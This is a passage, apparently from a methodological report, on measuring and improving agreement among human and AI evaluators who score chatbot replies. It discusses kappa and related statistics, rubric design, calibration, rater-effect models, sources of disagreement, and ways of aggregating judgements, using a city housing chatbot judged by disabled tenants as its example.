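The two evaluators now agree on 90 of the 100 replies instead of 80, but kappa has fallen from 0.38 to 0.11. Since each labels 94% of replies "fine", they would agree on almost 89% even if they assigned their labels at random at that rate. Their actual agreement is little more than one point above that, out of a possible 11 or so. Alpha is almost the same as kappa, at 0.12.

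Kappa can be negative even when agreement is high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of the form of legal summaries had a kappa of −0.11, although they matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. This can happen when most ratings fall into the same category. Such data are common in safety tests, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports plain agreement alongside chance-corrected statistics.

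Critics also object to how kappa defines chance. If two evaluators both say "fine" most of the time because most replies really are fine, kappa still counts much of their agreement as luck. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls it unrealistic to assume that people always guess. Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic, uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when one answer dominates. It gives 0.71 for the first table and 0.89 for the second.

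The officials shouldn't switch statistics just because the other one gives a higher number. In the second table, at least one evaluator flagged 11 replies, but both flagged only one of them. That is a serious problem if the test is meant to find disrespectful replies, and an AC1 of 0.89 doesn't show it. The officials should publish all four counts. They could also check agreement on a separate set of replies that includes more bad ones.

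### Why a kappa of 0.4 has no fixed meaning

Researchers often judge these statistics against a cut-off, but the cut-off varies. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) calls a kappa of 0.6 acceptable and generally recommends at least 0.8. *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) describes 0.639 as substantial agreement. For the intraclass correlation, *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of heel fracture scans, rates values below 0.40 as poor and values from 0.60 to 0.74 as good.

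These cut-offs are conventions. With a cut-off of 0.4, the first pair of evaluators fails with a kappa of 0.38. If the second evaluator had agreed with the first that one more reply was disrespectful, kappa would have been 0.42 and the pair would have passed.

Kappa also depends on the share of replies that are disrespectful. If two evaluators each catch 80% of disrespectful replies and wrongly flag 5% of the fine ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, their kappa is 0.58 when half the replies are disrespectful. When one in twenty is, their kappa is 0.33, although they are just as accurate. Kappa may therefore fall simply because a city has improved its chatbot.

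### Ways to raise consistency

The officials can act before, during or after the scoring.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer definitions | Rulings on borderline cases | A more specific rubric | The author's opinion settles questions that evaluators might have answered differently |
| Anchor examples | Replies with agreed scores | A reference point for each score | Old mistakes become the standard |
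| Training rounds | Practice replies and feedback | Evaluators who apply the rubric alike | Evaluators may learn to copy the trainer |
| Calibration sessions | The evaluators' own conflicting scores | A shared reading of the rubric, often with new rules | Confident people may talk others out of a sound view |
| Adjudication | Disputed replies and each side's reasons | One final score per reply | The dispute disappears from the results |
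| Repeat items | Replies that the same person scores twice | A measure of that person's consistency | Memory makes people look steadier, and learning makes them look less steady |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Overlapping scores from several evaluators | Scores adjusted for harshness | A justified objection may count as harshness |
| Dawid-Skene model | Several people's labels for each reply | A probable true label, and each person's error rates | A minority view may count as error |

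*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) tested clearer definitions on 307 people who labelled images. Some were given specific rules (comparable to "no faster than 55 miles per hour") and others a vague standard (comparable to "no excessive speed"). Those with complete rules were 14% more accurate. Extra pay for accurate work raised accuracy by only 3%. But people with both rules and extra pay took 32% longer per image than people with neither.

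Anchor examples can work better than written rules. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities, who decided whether to remove comments, and 60 people from two demographic groups, who rated how toxic posts were. For each item, participants saw either written guidelines or similar past cases with the group's decisions. Those who saw past cases marked the ones that applied, and the marked cases determined the verdict. In four of the five groups, this method matched the group's known judgements more often than the guidelines did, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant only when the marked cases determined the verdict, not when participants could look at the cases and then decide for themselves.

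The housing officials could give evaluators scored replies about broken lifts, rent arrears and noisy neighbours. They would have to make sure that disabled tenants had agreed to the scores.

### A rubric of more than 300 lines

Writing down more rules helps only if evaluators use them. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime for the technology company Cisco. The harassment definition has more than 300 lines, including required elements, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. People and AI models then used the same definitions to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The table shows how often three people, or three models from different companies, did not all agree on whether the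 user intended harm.

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three AI models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, the people disagreed with each other on about 118 of the 392 conversations, and the models on about 33. Berlin and Swanda's explanation is that people can't keep so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition, while a model rereads the whole text for every conversation.

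Much of the gap may simply be due to people forgetting one rule. The definition lists piracy as a non-violent crime, but three of the four people who labelled the conversations did not flag about 100 near-identical requests, such as how to download a copyrighted film for free. The comparison used labels from only three of the four. If the person who did flag the requests was among those three, the forgotten rule accounts for most of the 118 splits, and a short reminder might have prevented them. In the other two categories, the people did almost as well as the models.

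Some people also filed a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, instead of judging each category separately. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category would probably reduce that. The study is good evidence that people don't reliably follow a very long rubric, but weaker evidence that models are generally more than three times as consistent as people. For their tenants, the officials should keep the rubric short and use practice replies to find which rules people miss.

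### Practice, feedback and discussion

Practice without feedback seems to do little to improve agreement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence and later labelled some of the same material again. Their agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which could easily be chance. Agreement among experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405, while agreement among non-experts did not improve.

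Discussion between rounds has a larger effect. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, two people labelled psychological defence mechanisms in batches of ten conversations. After each batch, they discussed their disagreements and updated the instructions. Their agreement (kappa) over four batches was 0.496, 0.426, 0.642 and 0.667. It fell in the second batch, after the researchers introduced a simpler procedure, so officials who stop after one disappointing round may stop too early. The later figures are fairly convincing because each batch contained new conversations. On the full set of 200 conversations, kappa was 0.639.

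Many reported gains in agreement are less convincing because people labelled the same items both times. In *SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), two researchers assessed 29 science lessons with a kappa of 0.227. They then met twice to settle disagreements and agree on rules, and when they scored the same lessons again, kappa rose to 0.724. Some of that rise could come from remembering the meetings. A later check during the main work, in which both researchers scored 24 lessons and reached 0.858, is better evidence. In *DeliChess* (2026), trainees' average kappa against a set of reference labels rose from 0.494 to 0.884, but only after they had seen the reference labels. *DeliChess* warns that the second figure does not measure independent agreement.

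Discussion also can't remove every dispute, so the officials should decide in advance when to stop. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people agreed on one question in 65.0% of 120 cases, and in 74.2% after recalibration. The researchers then settled the remaining disputes at a meeting where the two sides examined the evidence, rather than repeating rounds until agreement reached a target. They kept the original labels, just as *STAR*'s researchers kept the first two scores beside the arbitrator's.

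Keeping the original labels matters because an adjudicator may side with the wrong person. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a third person joined two who had already been marking stigma. In that round, the newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%, and full agreement fell to 39%. The group discussed the disputes and revised its guidelines. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether the newcomer was oversensitive or the other two had been missing something. If the first disabled tenant to join a panel of city staff scored replies this differently, the staff might assume she needed more training.

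In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert reviewed 100 posts that people had labelled differently in a dataset about sexism, and judged that 76% of the disagreements were valid, with a reasonable justification for the minority's label. This is one expert's opinion, but it suggests that adjudicators who routinely side with the majority will discard many sensible judgements.

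### Scoring the same reply twice

An evaluator who gives the same reply a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Friday will not agree reliably with anyone else. The officials can detect this by having evaluators score a few replies twice, far enough apart that they are unlikely to remember their first scores.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of the two AI responses in each pair on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Of 24 repeated ratings, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none differed by more than one point. People in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* were much less consistent. The alpha between each person's earlier and later labels averaged 0.442, not far above the 0.327 between different people. Some of the changes may have been improvements,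 since people can learn from the task.

Testers can also use repeat items to decide how much each person's answers should count. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others into a reliability score. For the housing test, the officials should give agreement with others zero weight. Otherwise, four disabled tenants on a panel of twenty could answer with perfect consistency and still get low reliability scores, because most of the other panel members see the compliment differently.

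### Adjusting for harsh evaluators

Some evaluators remain harsh or lenient even after training. The many-facet Rasch model estimates how harsh each one is and adjusts for it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that an evaluator gives score k rather than the score below it. θ is the quality of the reply, δ is how hard it is to score well on the question, ρ is the evaluator's severity, and τₖ is how hard that evaluator finds it to move up to score k. Suppose the right side equals 1 for the step from 4 to 5 when the evaluator has average severity (ρ = 0). Then the odds of a 5 over a 4 are about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance if those are the only two options. For a harsher evaluator with ρ = 1, the chance is 50%. The model adjusts for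 severity, so a 4 from the harsher evaluator leads to a higher estimate of the reply's quality than a 4 from the average one.

The model works only if the evaluators' assignments overlap. If one tenant scores only replies about repairs, another scores only replies about rent, and nobody scores both, no calculation can show whether low scores for repairs come from bad replies or a harsh tenant.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries by 15 people. T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest plain average of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems that had learned from human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries, partly because harsh raters had scored those two systems. The size of this change is uncertain. A joint version of the model didn't work, so the researchers fitted it separately to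 each system's scores, and the adjusted scores may not be on quite the same scale. They call the result a proof of concept.

In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions that uses AI models as judges, the harshest judge's scores on English conversations were almost a point below the most lenient judge's. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first on a plain average and second or third after correction. The plain average apparently left out judges from the same family as the model being tested, so Opus 4.8, which was also the harshest judge, did not lower its own score.

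*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models typically assume that the order of scoring makes no difference and that a person is equally severe towards everything they score. But tired evaluators may become harsher, and disabled tenants may be strict only about replies that mention disability. If these tenants object to many such replies, the standard model treats part of their objection as general severity and raises the chatbot's adjusted score. The adjustment would then remove some of the information that the officials recruited these tenants to provide.

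The Dawid-Skene model, from 1979, is for labels such as "disrespectful" and "fine". It typically starts with an initial estimate of the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each evaluator catches disrespectful replies and how often they wrongly flag fine ones. It then gives the more reliable evaluators more weight, estimates the labels again, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing much.

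Suppose 20% of replies are disrespectful. One evaluator catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the fine replies. Two others each catch 50% and wrongly flag 10%. If the first calls a reply disrespectful and the other two call it fine, a majority vote would label it fine, but the model gives a 58% probability that it is disrespectful.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three labels per item, in which Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels and majority voting 85.4%. When simulated annotators made different kinds of mistakes on different categories, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% and majority voting 79.4%. Dawid-Skene therefore works well when there is a true label to recover. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) notes that the method ignores how hard each item is, so an evaluator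 who happens to get the hardest replies may look careless.

Dawid-Skene assumes that each reply has one true label, which is more of a problem when the question is about respect. If sixteen people accept compliments about disability and four object, the model will probably estimate that the four often flag acceptable replies, and will give their labels less weight next time. The officials can use it to combine several housing lawyers' verdicts on eviction deadlines. For condescension, they could run it on disabled tenants' labels alone, though it would still treat differences among those tenants as mistakes.

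### Agreeing on the wrong answer

A rise in agreement is an improvement only if the evaluators are agreeing about the right thing. The easiest way to get perfect agreement is to tell everyone to score every reply 4, and dropping anyone who disagrees with the majority also works, but the officials would learn nothing about the chatbot from either method.

Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, had two experts judge whether pairs of Chinese government directives concerned the same policy. The experts agreed with each other on 88.2% of the pairs (kappa 0.730), but each agreed with the project's original labels on only about 43% to 45%. The original instructions told people to call two directives unrelated only if their subjects were clearly different, while the experts used a stricter definition. Their high kappa shows that they understood the stricter definition in the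 same way, but not whether it is better than the original.

A detailed definition can also lead all evaluators to miss the same cases. Berlin and Swanda's first definition of harassment excluded political criticism of public figures. A model following it missed 26 conversations that people had labelled as harassment, most of them requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four labellers had agreed that 23 of the 26 were harassment. If they had followed the first definition perfectly, they would have agreed just as fully that those 23 were not harassment.

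Evaluators can agree closely even when the rating scale is faulty. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine AI models to rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. On the question about violence, the models' agreement (alpha) was 0.758, which many researchers would accept. But a Rasch analysis showed that moving up one step on the five-answer scale did not reliably mean a more violent comment. People's ratings had shown a similar problem on the question about genocide, and the creators of the original dataset had reduced its five answers to two.

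The housing officials could train staff to score replies for courtesy, and the staff could reach a kappa of 0.9 while giving the remark about determination top marks every time. To catch such errors, the officials should ask some disabled tenants who took no part in the training to score a sample of the same replies without seeing the rubric. If the trained evaluators agree with each other but not with those tenants, the officials should question the rubric before holding more training.

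## Telling error from disagreement about values

Suppose one tenant gives the remark about determination a score of 1 and another gives it a 5. One of them may have clicked the wrong number, or they may have read the rubric differently, imagined different people receiving the reply, or disagreed about what respect requires. The officials need to find out which, because retraining won't change the mind of a tenant who understood the rubric and rejects it, and a mistaken score shouldn't be reported as a difference of opinion.

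Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They cite a study in which managers treated low agreement as the workers' fault and rejected many workers' labels without paying for them. When disagreement is that widespread, the fault is more likely to lie in the instructions or the material.

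### Four sources of disagreement

| Source | Example from the chatbot test | Pattern in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | A tired tenant clicks 5 instead of 1 | The same person gives the same reply a different score later | Breaks, feedback and a chance to correct scores |
| Unclear instructions | Some tenants score the reply, others the whole conversation | Each person is consistent, but the gap closes when the wording changes | Rewrite the rubric and rate again |
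| Missing context | The chatbot suggests that somebody help the tenant with a form, and nobody knows whether she asked for help | Scores converge when evaluators see the earlier messages | Supply the information or drop the item |
| Different values | One tenant welcomes praise for coping with a disability, another finds it demeaning | The gap survives repetition, clearer wording and more context | Keep both judgements and decide openly whose standard applies |

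Asking people to rate the same item again is the best way to find slips. Suppose 200 tenants rate a reply and 20 call it disrespectful. If all 200 think it is fine and one rating in ten is a random slip, only about two of those 20 will call it disrespectful again. If the 20 meant what they said, nearly all of them will repeat their rating. Yet Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research mention measuring whether people's answers stay consistent when they are asked again. One of their interviewees doubted that anybody had ever done it.

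Testers can also plant items with known answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* describes showing people pairs of identical responses to check whether they noticed. In *WarBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, about one card in ten contained a deliberate error, and evaluators learned immediately whether they had caught it.

Neither check detects a misunderstanding, because someone who misreads the rubric once will probably misread it the same way again. Better wording also cannot supply missing facts. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Whether a sentence containing it is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and the sentence alone may not reveal that.

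*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) gives a rare estimate of how much disagreement comes from each of these sources. Three people answered questions about what toxic Reddit comments implied. They then reviewed 47 of the English comments, corrected their own errors and classified the remaining disagreements. Depending on the question, all three had originally given the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments. Errors explained the disagreement on another 2% to 21%. Many of the other answers differed but were compatible. For example, one person thought a comment criticised Turkey's president and another thought it criticised his government. With errors corrected and compatible answers counted as agreement, the three agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different perspectives that all three considered valid. But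 the sample included only comments on which they had already agreed about more basic matters, such as toxicity, so it may understate how often people disagree because of their values.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that disagreement among experts can be a matter of principle. They had four language models reply to invented messages about mental health topics such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring rubric and discussing their differences. Each then scored all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

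| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Average from A | Average from B | Average from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
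| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All the correlations are poor by the usual conventions. Even the average of the three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of only 0.223 to 0.556.

Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, where scores differed from the average for the reply by 0.598 and 0.566 points, and least on ADHD, at 0.461. But the figure in their table for replies that might reinforce hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small for a five-point scale. The two categories are also near opposite ends of a list of ten, which makes a chance difference more likely.

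In interviews after the scoring, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Expert A put safety first and generally accepted replies that avoided harm. Expert B asked whether a reply would lead the user to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat. Expert C stressed cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its user. C therefore gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 96% of those that A gave a 4.

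Jafari and colleagues conclude that discussion can't resolve such differences. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and more practice might only have made them conform. To settle the matter, somebody would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. And as Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," while discussion can reveal a correct answer only if there is one.

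### Could more training have helped?

The difference between A and C over disclaimers does look like a disagreement about values, but the rubric made it worse. A score of 2 was for replies that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 was for replies that state the chatbot's role clearly and recommend professional care when needed. A reply that has no disclaimer, stays within its limits and recommends a doctor fits neither description. C apparently based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. If the rubric had included separate items for the disclaimer and the recommendation, the two might have agreed on what each reply contained and disagreed only about whether a disclaimer is necessary.

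The negative alpha is also weaker evidence than it seems. Jafari and colleagues interpret it as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But if one person gave every reply a 4 and another gave them all a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither had ranked any reply above another. C gave almost every reply a 2, which has a similar effect. The small positive correlation for boundaries suggests that the psychiatrists' rankings of the replies agreed slightly.

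In Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores mean that C rated the replies as safer than the others did. Jafari and colleagues instead take these scores to mean that C saw more danger. Either their account of C's outlook is partly wrong, or C made an ordinary error and read the scale backwards.

Some of the disagreement may come from missing context. Each psychiatrist saw a single message and reply, and Expert B said that two raters might imagine different patients. The study also can't measure rating slips, because no psychiatrist scored the same reply twice. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the study can't separate a clinical philosophy from one person's habits. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the possibility that better calibration would help, and they present the study as proof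 that such disagreement can occur. It is good evidence that experts can still disagree widely after reasonable preparation, but it can't show that the disagreement is permanent, because it didn't test further training.

Other clinicians have agreed much more after more preparation. VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In an early trial, reported in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), pairs of clinicians rated the same conversation differently 57% of the time, which its developers attributed partly to limited training and unclear options. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial with a revised rubric, a form with 30 specific items, more training, and feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha reached 0.77, and the reported splits imply that pairs of clinicians differed only about 17% of the time.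 The two trials used different conversations, and in the later one a single judgement that no risk was present determined all five ratings, so the improvement isn't a reliable measure of how much training can help.

It also doesn't prove that the clinicians came to hold the same values. All six worked for the company that developed the test. On their form, a reply lost marks if it didn't disclose that it came from an AI, which would have settled the dispute between A and C by instruction. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots for adolescents, three clinicians reached an alpha of only 0.55 despite two calibration rounds. They struggled to agree on how far a chatbot should ask about risk when asking might introduce new worries.

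Clinicians may find it easier to agree about a person's condition than about what a chatbot should say. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently judged the suicide risk in 20 online posts and agreed closely, with weighted kappas between 0.938 and 0.957. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the housing officials should ask separately what a reply contains and whether it is acceptable.

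### Inferring an evaluator's rules

Interviews are expensive, and people can't always report accurately why they made a judgement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead infer each evaluator's implicit rules from their scores. An AI model marks which features each conversation contains, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. Software then looks for combinations of features that predict when each evaluator will call a conversation unsafe. Comparing two evaluators' rules shows where they differ.

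To check the method, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules reflected the difference. The rules inferred for five AI models without such instructions correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the models' judgements on new examples.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to part of the DICES dataset in which 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations. Some people called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. The researchers class this as a failure to follow the task. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers class these objections as signs of an ambiguous policy. They also found that some rules differed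 between demographic groups, and they treat these as differences in values.

These labels are plausible, but the inferred rules alone don't justify them. Somebody who thinks a chatbot should end an abusive conversation could give the same scores as somebody who misread the task. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what people disagree about but not why. It is mainly useful for suggesting what to ask. The officials could do a simple version by hand, marking which replies contain a compliment, a refusal or an offer of help, then checking which of these each tenant tends to score low.

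### How much disagreement to keep

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the field too often mistakes agreement for quality. They object to dropping dissenters, taking majority votes and applying statistical corrections that treat people as "noisy sensors". Even unanimous answers may be insincere, because workers who fear losing their pay learn to guess what the client wants.

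This is a strong argument against assuming that the majority is right, but a weaker one for the claim that disagreement generally reflects people's experience. Munir and colleagues cite research in which disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones reached 71%, and say that local experts could resolve it by discussing the context. If so, much of that disagreement came from missing information. Their review also covers only seven mostly technical conferences, so it may miss better practice elsewhere.

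The opposing view is that some disagreement is error, and that keeping it makes the results worse. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for disagreement that comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes. It recommends that testers fix this noise and study disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. If the 20 objections in the earlier example were slips, publishing them as a minority view would describe a group that doesn't exist.

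*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses evaluators' backgrounds to try to remove noise while keeping systematic differences between groups. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the true labels, it recovered them better than traditional methods did. But with real tenants it might, like the Dawid-Skene model, treat differences among disabled people as mistakes.

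Evaluators can also identify their own errors. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled how pairs of sentences were related and explained their labels. Later they read everyone's explanations and said which ones they accepted. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. This method can keep a label that only one person chose, though a person who sees three others disagree may give up a sound view.

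### A procedure for the housing chatbot

Suppose twenty tenants have scored 60 replies. The officials should first have them score about 15 again two weeks later, using the same rubric and without seeing anybody's earlier scores. The set should include replies that divided the tenants and replies on which they agreed, since the latter show how much scores drift anyway. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators rescored a set of texts, including many that had divided them widely, and the correlation between two of them rose from a very low level to 0.678. Some of that rise was likely even without any better understanding, because unusually large gaps tend to shrink when people score again. Where a tenant's two scores differ, the officials can ask which one she stands by.

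Next, they should look at the replies that still divide tenants whose own ratings are consistent, and clarify the rubric. They might split an item that combines two questions, specify that only the chatbot's reply counts, and show what the tenant had written earlier. They should avoid accidentally settling a question of values, for example by adding a rule that praise for coping with a disability is disrespectful. Tenants who think that rule is wrong could still apply it, so their ratings could agree even though they disagree about values.

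In the next round of rating, the officials should ask each tenant what score the rubric requires for each reply and whether the tenant personally finds the reply respectful. If the tenants still differ on the required score, the rubric probably remains unclear. If they converge on the score but still differ on whether the reply is respectful, they probably disagree about values. Half the panel could use the old rubric in this round, so that the officials can separate the effect of the new wording from that of practice. With ten people in each half, only a large difference between the halves would be convincing.

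Finally, the officials should interview the tenants who still disagree with the majority, and some of the majority too, since most of the panel may share a misunderstanding. They should speak to each tenant alone, before she hears the others' reasons. If she says she objects to the compliment in the reply about the broken lift, they can show her the reply with and without it. If her score rises when the compliment is removed, her explanation is credible. If it doesn't, the officials should ask what else in the reply bothers her. If she still has an objection after these steps and has explained it, they should record it as her judgement instead of retraining her.

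## Combining judgements into a result

After removing slips and misunderstandings, the officials still have to turn the remaining judgements into a verdict on each reply. Suppose 100 people judge the reply about the broken lift, and 9 of the 90 who are not disabled find it disrespectful, as do 8 of the 10 disabled tenants. Only 17% of the whole group object, so the reply passes by a large majority, although 80% of the disabled tenants object to it.

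### One reply under several rules

To compare rules that use scores, suppose everyone who finds the reply disrespectful gives it a 1, everyone else gives it a 5, and the pass mark is 4. The juries in the last two rows come from the same 100 people and decide by majority.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 17% find it disrespectful | Pass |
| Mean of all scores | 4.32 | Pass |
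| Separate scores by group | 4.6 from non-disabled people, 1.8 from disabled tenants | None without a further rule |
| Score of the worst-off group | 1.8 | Fail |
| Jury of 6 disabled and 6 non-disabled people | 13% of possible juries call it disrespectful | Pass |
| Jury of 8 disabled and 4 non-disabled people | 59% of possible juries call it disrespectful | Fail |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out three arguments for majority rule, including Kenneth May's 1952 theorem and Condorcet's jury theorem. May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for any set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds to a change of votes in the right direction. Condorcet's theorem implies that if 101 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is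 right about 98% of the time. But if each is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If disabled tenants' judgement is the standard, most non-disabled evaluators are wrong about this reply, so recruiting 900 more of them wouldn't help.

The third argument is that majority rule satisfies as many people as possible. This maximises total benefit only if everyone has the same stake. If stakes differ, each vote should be weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. In the example, a disabled tenant's vote would have to count more than twelve times as much as anybody else's before the reply failed. That might be a fair weight for people whom the reply describes, but nobody knows how to measure it. The problem probably occurs in real evaluations too. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had implicit rules that marked some conversations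 as unsafe when the majority had called them safe.

The mean reflects how strongly people feel. If the 17 objectors had given the reply a 3 instead of a 1, it would have scored 4.66. But if all ten disabled tenants gave a reply a 1 and everyone else gave it a 5, the mean would still be 4.6, so the disabled tenants on this panel could never fail a reply by themselves.

The best reason to calculate separate scores is that they show the conflict, but they don't give the officials a verdict. Giving the two groups equal weight produces a mean score of 3.2, which is a fail, but weighting their votes the same way finds that 45% object, which is still a pass.

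Using the worst-off group's score resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. It suits a test meant to protect people from harm, because a large group's approval can't offset harm to a small group. Applied strictly, though, it ranks a chatbot that both groups score 2.0 above one that disabled tenants score 1.9 and everybody else scores 5. It is also sensitive to chance. If the officials divided a panel into 20 groups of ten, and each person had a one-in-ten chance of objecting regardless of group, there would be a 77% chance that at least one group had three or more objectors.

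In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed the jury approach for software that detects toxic comments. Using 107,620 comments labelled by 17,280 people, they trained a model to predict how each of those people would label a new comment. A moderator chooses the characteristics of twelve jurors, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The software then draws many juries that fit the description, predicts their votes, and reports the median jury's verdict and how many juries agree with it. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict. In a trial, 16 moderators chose juries whose share of non-White members was 2.9 times that of the dataset's labellers. These juries reversed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions.

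Whoever runs a jury-based system must decide openly whose views count, whereas in a standard classifier this depends on who happened to label the data. But whoever picks the jurors can also determine the result, as the last two rows of the table show. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that racist jurors would produce a racist model. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. More recent methods leave the same choice open. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026), for example, presents a model of many groups' judgements but states that choosing which viewpoint to prioritise is still a normative decision.

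### Whether a small group should have a veto

The officials could let disabled tenants veto a reply. The tenants' stake best justifies a veto when the reply is about disability. A veto treats passing and failing differently, which violates one of May's conditions, but courts also treat guilt and innocence differently when they presume innocence. The city could similarly presume that a remark about disabled people is unfit to send until the disabled tenants accept it. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) also allow that a stakeholder representative's veto may be justified in a public system, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*.

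The group should hold the veto jointly. If any one of the ten tenants could block a reply, and each rejected 5% of good replies by mistake, they would block 40% of the good replies. If blocking took six of the ten, they would almost never block a good reply by mistake.

The officials could also apply the veto to certain faults instead of giving it to a group. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a system for evaluating how human a chatbot sounds, treats serious faults such as invented facts or safety breaches as a "one-vote veto", so a reply with any of them fails, however good it is otherwise. If disabled tenants helped to write the list of faults, it could include praising someone for coping with a disability. Staff could then apply the list to thousands of replies.

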